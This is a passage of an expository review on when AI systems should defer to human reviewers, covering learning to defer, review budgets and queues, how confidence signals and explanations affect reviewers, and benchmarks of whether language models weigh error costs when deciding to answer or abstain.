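Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half the images, but on only 62% when they made up 90%. Average accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either lopsided mix. This is the opposite of the problem in airport screening, where people miss rare targets. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and grew suspicious of giving the same answer many times in a row. Their evidence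 for this explanation is exploratory, and the participants were not experts and received no feedback. Telling reviewers what mix to expect would be an easy precaution.

### Learning where the person does better

Instead of assuming a fixed reviewer accuracy, a system can learn which cases the person handles better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this learning to defer. They train the system to minimise the loss of the whole team:

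Σ [(1 − s) × loss of the system's answer + s × loss of the person's answer]

where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it does not. If the person's loss were the same on every case, this would be the ordinary reject option with a fixed penalty. Their example of why it matters is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. The reject option would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, the model should defer fewer of that group's cases.

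Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training loss for this purpose by treating "defer" as one more class. For each training case, the loss is

−log q(right class) − (1 if the person was right, otherwise 0) × log q(defer)

where q is the network's output for each option and the outputs add up to 1. If class k has a true probability of p_k and the person is right with probability h, the average loss is lowest when q_k = p_k ÷ (1 + h) and q(defer) = h ÷ (1 + h). "Defer" therefore gets the highest output exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the best automatic answer. With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a person who is right 80% of the time, the outputs are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, so the system defers. This version treats reviews as free.

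The method needs the person's answer as well as the right answer for each training case, which takes a lot of work if there are several reviewers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if every member of a team of ten fraud analysts had to judge every deferred case, the team could handle only a tenth as many. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling reduces the data needed, but it cannot show that one doctor is bad at diagnosing one disease. They also tested their method on simulated decision-makers, so their results are weak evidence about real ones.

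Measuring even a single accuracy rate takes many cases. If a reviewer gets 75 of 100 deferred cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 82%, so the reviewer may be no better than a model that gets 70% of those cases right. The accuracy of human review may also change as reviewers gain experience or leave. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in experts' behaviour and availability as outside its analysis. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* keeps learning from reviewers' delayed answers during use, but it receives answers only for the cases it defers.

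### Spending a fixed number of reviews

When reviewers can take only a fixed number of cases, they should still get those where a review saves the most, but the saving now depends on their own accuracy too. If each review takes the same time, the saving to rank by is r(x) − e(x). Suppose there is time to review one of these three cases:

| Case | Chance that the system is wrong | Chance that the reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Expected saving |
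|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Unusual but clear image | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Possible serious illness | 0.10 | 0.02 | 60 | 4.8 |

Ranking by uncertainty would put the blurred image first, although reviewing it saves the least. If reviews take different amounts of time, ranking cases by saving per minute is a good approximation.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, apply this idea to answers from language models. They rank each answer by

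review value = risk of error × repairability × impact ÷ cost of the review

where repairability is how readily the available evidence allows a correction. A wrong number copied from a table is easy to fix, while a claim that overstates what a study found may have no single right correction.

A test of this used 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both selected almost only wrong answers. But a review could correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by review value, and only about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

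No people took part in this test. Park and colleagues assigned repairability by type of error and counted an answer as fixed only if the data contained a definite correction. A real reviewer could also withhold an answer that they could not correct. This matters because, when errors were weighted by severity, ranking by review value left a share unreviewed that was about 12 percentage points higher than ranking by risk alone. Ranking by review value selected 93% of the wrong numbers and none of the claims with an overstated scope. An operator should therefore count preventing harm as part of a review's value, even when no correction is possible.

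### When reviews form a queue

A fixed number of reviews is a simplification, because cases usually arrive at irregular times and wait. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model this as a queue. Cases arrive at random, each with a risk score s between 0 and 1, and the system must immediately decide each one or add it to the reviewers' queue. The system also alternates between reliable periods and unreliable ones, in which the same score means a higher expected cost of error. The best policy is to send a case to a person if

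expected cost of an automatic error ≥ labour cost of a review + shadow price

The shadow price is the long-run cost of making the review queue one case longer. It rises with the backlog, so the threshold for sending a case to a person rises too. In one simulation, the expected cost of an error in reliable periods is 50 × s², where s is the case's score, and a review costs 2 in labour. With a shadow price of zero, the system should send every case with a score of at least √(2 ÷ 50), or 0.20. If a backlog raises the shadow price to 6, the threshold rises to √(8 ÷ 50), or 0.40.

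In unreliable periods the expected cost of an error doubles to 100 × s². With the shadow price still at 6, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so more cases go to people. But an unreliable system also leads to more reviews later, which can raise the shadow price. If the shadow price rose to 20, the threshold would be 0.47, above the original 0.40. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls as long as the rise in the cost of errors outweighs the rise in the shadow price.

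It can be proved that beyond a certain load, no policy can stop the review queue from growing without limit. Suppose cases arrive at 10 a minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 a minute, for a total of 6. A safety standard requires people to review 40% of cases when the system is reliable and 80% when it is unreliable. If the system is unreliable 20% of the time, reviewers must handle an average of 4.8 cases a minute, which is within their capacity. If it is unreliable 60% of the time, the average rises to 6.4, and the operator has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer cases or lower the standard.

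In the simulation, the average cost per minute was 58.4 with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded to the queue, and 26.1 with one that also responded to reliability. Responding to reliability lowered the cost only slightly but cut the rate of severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%. The comparison with a fixed threshold is doubtful, because the standard formula for such queues gives a cost of only about 23 a minute for a fixed threshold of 0.3 in the same setting, less than that of the policy presented as optimal. The large gap probably comes from a badly chosen fixed threshold. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 cases a minute instead of 6, but a higher capacity would lower the cost of a fixed threshold further. The theorems do not depend on these figures, but they assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue.

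### Asking about part of a case

A reviewer's time goes further if the system asks only about the parts of a case where a person adds most. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study this for peer review, where the aim is to predict a paper's average rating from scores on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model scores every aspect, and a person scores only a few. Under a linear model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

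(effect of the person's score on the rating)² × (variance in the person's score that the AI scores don't explain)

Suppose aspect scores run from 0 to 1. Moving originality from 0 to 1 changes the rating by 3 points, and once the AI scores are known, the person's originality score still has a standard deviation of 0.2. The value of asking the person about originality is 3² × 0.2² = 0.36. If moving clarity from 0 to 1 changes the rating by 4 points but the remaining standard deviation is only 0.1, the value of asking about clarity is 4² × 0.1² = 0.16. A person's time is therefore better spent on originality, even though clarity affects the rating more. A constant bias in the AI scores doesn't matter, because the predictor can correct for it.

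In tests on up to 3,408 conference submissions, the average error of predictions that used human scores on three aspects was within 0.013 rating points of the error with all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and human scores disagreed, worked substantially worse. The rule chose the same aspects for every paper, so an organiser could have asked all reviewers about those aspects. A language model had extracted the "human" scores from reviews that people had written, and Tan and colleagues expect accuracy to be lower with scores collected separately.

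### How reviewers respond to what they see

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what the system shows them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people look for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred. With each photograph, participants saw the system's prediction, a message that it had deferred, both or neither. Telling them about the deferral without showing the prediction made them significantly more accurate. By design, the system's predictions were wrong on half of these photographs, so showing them was less likely to help than it would be with a more accurate system. Even so, it seems sensible to have reviewers answer before they see the system's prediction, and then combine the two.

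Confidence figures help people when right answers get higher figures than wrong ones. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time, and could then change their answer. When right advice came with high confidence and wrong advice with low confidence, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the confidence levels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points, and people often rejected right advice because its confidence was low.

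The helpful labels distinguished right from wrong advice perfectly, which is more than calibration requires, although Fregosi and colleagues call them calibrated. A real system that is well calibrated still makes some confident errors, so the 20 points are better read as an upper limit.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared confidence with a local reliability signal, the system's accuracy on similar past cases. They produced this signal by training a decision tree to predict where the main model would be wrong. In their experiment, 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI system was right in 80% of these cases.

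| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI output | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the system's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and local reliability | 81.5% |

Only confidence and local reliability significantly improved on having no AI output. Even with confidence shown, people were just 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the system alone, so reviewing every case would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than 40 times as much as a review.

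Both signals also made people more likely to follow the system when it was wrong but appeared reliable. Compared with seeing only the prediction, the odds of following it in those cases were 2.8 times as high with confidence and 1.9 times as high with local reliability. When the system was wrong and the signal was low, the odds fell by about 40% with confidence and about 45% with local reliability. The differences between the two signals were not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later medical article on a 272-person experiment of the same design, describes local reliability as especially valuable when the system was wrong but confident. The original data do not support that, since people followed such errors more often with the signal than without it.

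Explanations can have a similar effect. In the experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on its predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI system's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

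In another study, 80 students answered law school admission test questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The questions were chosen so that the model was right on six out of ten.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Followed the model when it was right | Gave the right answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
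| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the model's explanations helped a lot, and they were the only kind of help that made people more accurate than the model alone. The model's probabilities did not help, and they were often very high for wrong answers. The explanations may have helped more in this task because readers can check a verbal argument more easily than a verbal account of a visual pattern. But the two tasks also used different models, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

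Cohen and colleagues also had 100 students solve visual puzzles, again with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with various kinds of help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, so having a person review every answer gained almost nothing over using the system's answers directly. They then calculated how well deferral would have worked for the 20 students who saw probabilities. Accepting the system's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the student's answer otherwise, would have been right on 69.5% of the puzzles. Because this result was calculated after the experiment and from so few students, it still needs a test with new participants.

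## Do language models weigh these costs when left to decide for themselves?

In the systems described so far, a check outside the model compares the model's chance of being right with a threshold. Many software agents built on language models have no such check. Given an instruction such as "pay the outstanding invoices", the model itself decides whether to send each payment or ask first. To choose as Chow's rule would, it needs accurate estimates of its chance of being right and of the costs of errors and questions, and it must combine them correctly.

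### Thresholds that nobody set

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case with a hint, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to hand the case to a person. The hint gave every model the same accuracy figure, so if one model acted at 80% and another handed the case over, they probably differed in how sure they needed to be before acting, rather than in how sure they were.

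For each model, the researchers fitted a line to how often it asked at different accuracies. They call the accuracy where the line crossed 50% the implicit threshold. The last column of the table shows the error cost at which Chow's rule would give the same threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
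| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right, which no error cost can justify. The other thresholds are not wrong in themselves, because nobody had told the models the cost of an error. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent without changing any instructions. Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger of the two GPT-5 models was less cautious.

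The researchers then left out the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model hands 40% of cases to a person both without a hint and when the hint gives its accuracy as 85%, they infer that its self-estimate is 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, and it works less well for the several models that did not hand over steadily fewer cases as the stated accuracy rose.

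The models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely unrelated to their caution, so an operator has to measure both. For example, Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but also had one of the two highest thresholds for deciding a case without a person.

### Telling the model what an error costs

An obvious remedy is to tell the models the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of them that a wrong action costs four times as much as asking, which puts the correct threshold for acting at 75% confidence. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and asking at that threshold.

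| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and stated costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason. Reasoning alone didn't help it either, because its predictions improved but it asked less often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences mean little. Even the best result is modest, since the hint contained the accuracy and the prompt contained the cost ratio, and a one-line program could have used them to make every choice correctly.

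Models seem to do worse when they have to supply the probability themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models questions with a stated scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile when

p − (1 − p) × λ ≥ 0, and therefore p ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

A model should answer if it has at least a 9% chance of being right when the penalty is 0.1, and at least a 99% chance when the penalty is 100. The models' behaviour hardly changed across this range. They kept answering almost every question, including those from Humanity's Last Exam that they mostly got wrong, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

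The researchers then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the models decide. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. These scores are divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. So the stated confidence contained useful information that the models were not acting on.

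But all ten scores were below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50. An outside rule can apply the costs when a model fails to, but it relies on the model's probabilities, which were far too high on these questions.

Stated costs helped GPT-5-mini in one experiment but not in the other. The reason is unclear, but either of two differences could explain it. In the first experiment, the model received an accuracy figure and had a separate turn just to decide whether to act. In the second, it had to solve a hard problem, judge its own answer and apply the penalty in a single response.

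Still, models do not abstain at random. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared a cautionary prompt with a neutral one. GPT-4o declined 72% of the factual questions in SimpleQA under the cautionary prompt and 35% under the neutral one. With both prompts, and in all eight comparisons, models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that an internal sense of confidence guides such decisions, though in one phase of its experiments it told models to abstain below a stated confidence level.

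These results would make sense if a model has some idea of which cases are doubtful, but the number it declines depends more on its training and the wording of the prompt than on the cost of an error. An operator could try stating a threshold, such as 75%, instead of the costs, so that the model doesn't have to work out the threshold and risk getting it wrong.

### Training a model to apply the rule

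DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples. The examples showed how to subtract the accuracy given in the hint from 100% to get the error rate, multiply that by the cost ratio to get the expected cost of acting, and compare the result with 1, the cost of asking. With an accuracy of 80% and a cost ratio of 4, the expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. If the ratio is 8, the expected cost rises to 1.6 and the model should ask.

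The training covered three of the four kinds of decision, at cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. Afterwards, in eleven of twelve tests, the model chose correctly in 100% of cases, and in the other it did so in 98.3%. The tests included the film ratings, which were not in its training, and varied the wording of the costs.

The researchers then removed the hint. Accuracy fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

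Even the trained model's score of 84% is about what one would expect from a model with no knowledge of the individual case. A system that assumed an accuracy of 80% for every case would act at cost ratios of 2 and 4, where the thresholds are 50% and 75%, and ask at the other four, where they are 87.5% or higher. If the true accuracy is between 50% and 90%, at least five of those six choices (83%) are right. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice does depend on the case, the trained model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

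The training taught the model to compute the rule, which is the easy part and can be done by ordinary software. It wasn't designed to teach the model how likely it was to be right, and it didn't. That probability has to come from one of the methods for estimating confidence discussed earlier, or from records of how the system has done on similar cases.

A different kind of training works on both parts together. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models were "effectively penalty-blind" when a prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, much as Wang and colleagues found. It then builds the penalty into reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one. The model can then learn from its own results which questions to leave unanswered. Training with different penalties produced models suited to different levels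 of risk in logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions.

Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty it was given, so a hospital that wanted one threshold for room bookings and another for drug doses might need two models. The training also requires answers that can be checked exactly.

### Stocking decisions

The newsvendor rule tests a model's response to costs in a different way, because the model chooses how much to order rather than whether to act. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated stocking problems, some based on sales records from the clothing retailer H&M. The critical ratio was 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95, and the system had to place an order in every period.

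For each method, they measured the share of periods that ended with stock left over. In a simple newsvendor problem, this share should equal the critical ratio. Here stock carries over and orders can arrive late, so no method could match the ratio exactly. The useful figure is how far the share moves when the ratio rises. The results are for Gemini 3 Flash. The last column gives profit as a fraction of what the shop would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

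| Method | Share at 0.50 | Share at 0.80 | Share at 0.95 | Change | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 | 0.445 |
| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 | 0.501 |
| Formula advises, model orders | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 | 0.538 |
| Model alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 | 0.494 |

The more control the language model had over the order, the less the order responded to the costs. When it decided alone, the model kept nearly the same ample stock whether running out cost the same as having a unit left over or 19 times as much.

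The model nevertheless made more profit than the formula, because the formula assumed stable demand and reliable deliveries. The model could take into account that sales had doubled, that swimwear sells in summer or that an order had never arrived. In the problems where delivery times varied and a quarter of all orders got lost, the formula earned 0.154 and the model 0.353. When delivery times were fixed, the best method used the model to forecast demand and the formula to set the order. This division of labour seems sensible wherever the formula's assumptions roughly hold.

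People improved the results further when they had the final say. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants play three of the problems. Those who saw the combined system's recommendation and then chose the order themselves earned 0.534 on average, against 0.482 for the system alone. Participants who could only give the model general guidance every four periods earned 0.464.

Earlier models shared people's tendency to order too close to average demand. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured it with an anchoring factor α:

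order = mean demand + (1 − α) × (best order − mean demand)

An anchoring factor of 0 means the best order, and a factor of 1 means ordering the mean and ignoring the costs. GPT-4o scored close to 1 and GPT-4.1 about 0.4. For operation B, whose best buffer is 33.7 minutes, GPT-4o's factor would give a buffer of about 0 minutes and GPT-4.1's about 20. Of the five models tested, only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. A prompt asking for slower, more deliberate thinking reduced Qwen-2.5's factor from 0.70 to about 0.26.

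### Tests of newer models

These experiments used small or older models, so they may understate what the best current ones can do. The newest test of unequal costs, *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer. Models should refuse the other half, for example because a question rests on a false premise or leaves out something essential.

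Each question has its own error cost L, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a slip in an algebra exercise. Language models estimated these costs by repeatedly picking the most and least serious of four possible failures. On a sample of 1,500 questions, their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 people (a correlation of 0.71). A right answer or a justified refusal scores 1, a wrong answer −L and an unnecessary refusal −2. For a question that has an answer, the model should attempt it when

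p ≥ (L − 2) ÷ (1 + L)

which is 73% for an error cost of 10 and 94% for an error cost of 50.

GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the questions that had a right answer, the highest share of the 20 models, but it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused and ranked 14th overall. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first, with 62% of answerable questions correct and 92% of the questions it should have refused correctly refused.

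Longer reasoning did not reliably help. All four models tested with it answered more questions correctly, but they also refused fewer of the ones they should have refused. The overall score rose by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna, fell by about 0.06 for MiMo V2.5 and hardly changed for the other two. Reasoning had also made Qwen3.5-9B more likely to act in the experiment on loans and hotel bookings.

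A simple reminder about refusing raised all four models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13. An instruction to assess the risk of each question before answering had less consistent effects: it raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score more than the reminder did, but barely changed the scores of Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty judging the cost of an error from the question alone.

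The benchmark only partly tests whether models weigh costs, because half of its questions have no proper answer whatever an error would cost, and a model can gain a great deal just by recognising them. The main comparison also ran the models without extended reasoning. Still, the results show that a model that solves more problems doesn't necessarily choose better when to answer.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

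A long-running public ranking shows the same separation in the strongest models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention or a partly right answer 0. The net score is the average multiplied by 100.

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is more than 50%. In the terms of Chow's rule, an error is as bad as two abstentions, since it scores 2 points less than a right answer and an abstention scores 1 point less. This is a mild penalty compared with those in the screening example. The prompt doesn't include the scoring, only the statement that admitting ignorance is better than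 giving a wrong answer.

When the test launched in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, tied for the highest share, but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26% and its net score was higher than GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues blame tests that count only right answers, because a guess on such a test can never lower the score.

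Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version of the ranking, shows that the best net score has since risen from 4.8 at launch to 54, held by Gemini 4 Carbon, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 is right most often, on 68% of the questions, but its net score is 46. It must therefore be wrong on about 22% of the questions, and it abstains or is partly right on only about 10%. Its hallucination rate is roughly 69%.

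Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and doesn't fully answer the rest. It gives somewhat fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.1 and makes far fewer errors.

Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would score 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon 59. Gemini 4 Carbon moves ahead once the penalty exceeds about half the credit for a right answer. If the penalty were ten times that credit and neither model changed its behaviour, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 13 and Claude Fable 5.1 about −150. Claude Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the prompt stated such a penalty, but this ranking does not test that.

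A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, since a model can reach zero by never answering. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, so it answers at most about half of the questions correctly. That may still suit an agent that can look up what it does not know. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's gains on a broader index of ability to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

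### What developers ask of their models

Developers could reduce these differences by telling models how to weigh stakes against uncertainty. OpenAI does this in general terms in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) asks the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". For mistakes in carrying out a task, such as giving a wrong drug dose, OpenAI recommends limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds.

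In longer tasks, however, asking is not the default. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent with incomplete instructions is "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is reasonable, since an agent that stopped to ask about every missing detail would save people little work.

The guidance includes the right considerations, which are how uncertain the model is about the user's wishes and how much harm a mistake could do. But "as appropriate" leaves the threshold to the model, and in the experiments above, models given no cost figures used very different thresholds. An operator who needs a particular threshold has to supply it, and preferably enforce it with ordinary software.

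The advice on side effects may be more useful, because it makes mistakes less harmful and does not rely on the model to weigh the harm. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice and finds two that fit the description. If a wrong payment is as bad as asking the user 50 questions, the agent should pay only when it is at least 98% sure which invoice the user meant. If it can schedule the payment for the next day and let the user cancel it, a mistake might be only as bad as asking two questions, and being 50% sure would be enough.

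## What happened when such rules were tried on real decisions?

The river temperature study by Yu and colleagues combines most of the relevant elements: a trained model, unequal error costs, reviewers who can be wrong and a move to unfamiliar places. Tests on medical images and on a commercial decision model include fewer of these elements but use quite different data.

### Warnings for salmon on the Columbia River

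Water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. Yu and colleagues trained a group of decision-tree models to use the day's weather and river flow to tell whether the Columbia River at The Dalles was warmer than that. Using only days between August and November, they trained the models on 1,086 days before 2011, calibrated them on 488 days from 2011 to 2014, and tested them on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards. The combined model was right on 92.7% of the test days.

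With the costs given earlier (100 for a miss, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review), a day that the model calls safe goes to review when the risk of error exceeds 0.01, and a day that it calls too warm goes to review when the risk exceeds 0.333.

The researchers compared two ways to estimate that risk. Chow's rule used the model's own probabilities. EcoTrust trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from six kinds of signal, including confidence, disagreement within the group of models and distance from the training data. The results in the table assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. The cost in the first row is calculated from the saving the paper reports.

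| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering "too warm" above 50% | 0% | about 2.63 |
| Model alone, with that threshold adjusted for the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule with the model's own probabilities | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| EcoTrust | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Review of every day | 100% | 1 |

Adjusting the model's own threshold produced most of the saving, before a person reviewed any of the days. Two versions of learning to defer did worse than reviewing everything, at 1.048 and 1.310.

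EcoTrust ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but it cost 36% more. Extra reviews account for 0.13 of the 0.15 difference in cost.

We can infer from the reported costs and accuracies that the model alone made about 30 misses and 58 false alarms, and called about 511 days safe. EcoTrust sent about 532 days to a person and caught all 30 misses, so those days probably included nearly all the ones the model called safe. It had learned from 1,195 days with fewer than 100 errors, too few to establish that any kind of day has a risk below 1%. At a risk of exactly 1%, even 500 safe-looking days would contain only about five errors.

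Some of the model's own risk estimates were low enough to clear a day without review, so Chow's rule needed nearly 160 fewer reviews than EcoTrust. It let through at most one miss. AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases across the whole range of risk, but the cost here depended almost entirely on whether a risk was above or below 0.01.

The difference between the two methods is not very reliable. A single miss adds 0.08 to the daily cost, so two more misses under Chow's rule would have reversed the result.

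Chow's rule also needs a model with reasonable probabilities. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other models, and EcoTrust cost less than Chow's rule on six of them. With a model they had deliberately made overconfident, Chow's rule cost 1.478 a day and EcoTrust cost 0.566.

Most of that benefit seems to come from recalibration. A simpler method used the same labelled days to correct the model's confidence, separately for "safe" and "too warm" answers, and ignored the other signals. Its average daily cost over the 12 models was 0.008 lower than EcoTrust's, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing any one of EcoTrust's six signals changed its cost by at most 0.011.

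### How accurate the reviewer had to be

On the days that EcoTrust sent to review, the model was right 93.05% of the time, so reviewers had to be right more often than that to raise overall accuracy. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

The model did no worse on the days it handed over than on the rest, because the rule treats a miss as far more serious than a false alarm. It sends safe-looking days to a person even when the risk of error is small, and leaves doubtful warnings to the model.

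The 93% figure is based on accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally. When judged by cost, how accurate reviewers must be depends on the alternative. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, EcoTrust cost 1.994 a day, still less than the 2.63 for the model alone at its usual threshold. But the model alone with an adjusted threshold cost 0.596. For the same set of reviewed days, cost rises in proportion to the reviewers' error rate, so they would have to be right about 99.4% of the time for EcoTrust to match the adjusted model.

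Accounting for reviewers' accuracy improves the rule somewhat. When reviewers were 70% accurate, this adjustment reduced the share of days sent for review from 44.0% to 36.8% and the cost from 1.994 to 1.563.

### The same system at ten new stations

Yu and colleagues next applied the model to ten other river stations without retraining it. Its error rate there ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%.

EcoTrust includes a detector for unfamiliar inputs. If a day's measurements lie further from the training data than 95% of the training days did, the system sets the risk of error to at least 50%. The lower of the two error costs is 3, so the expected cost of an automatic decision is at least 1.5. This is more than the cost of a review, so the system sends every such day to a person.

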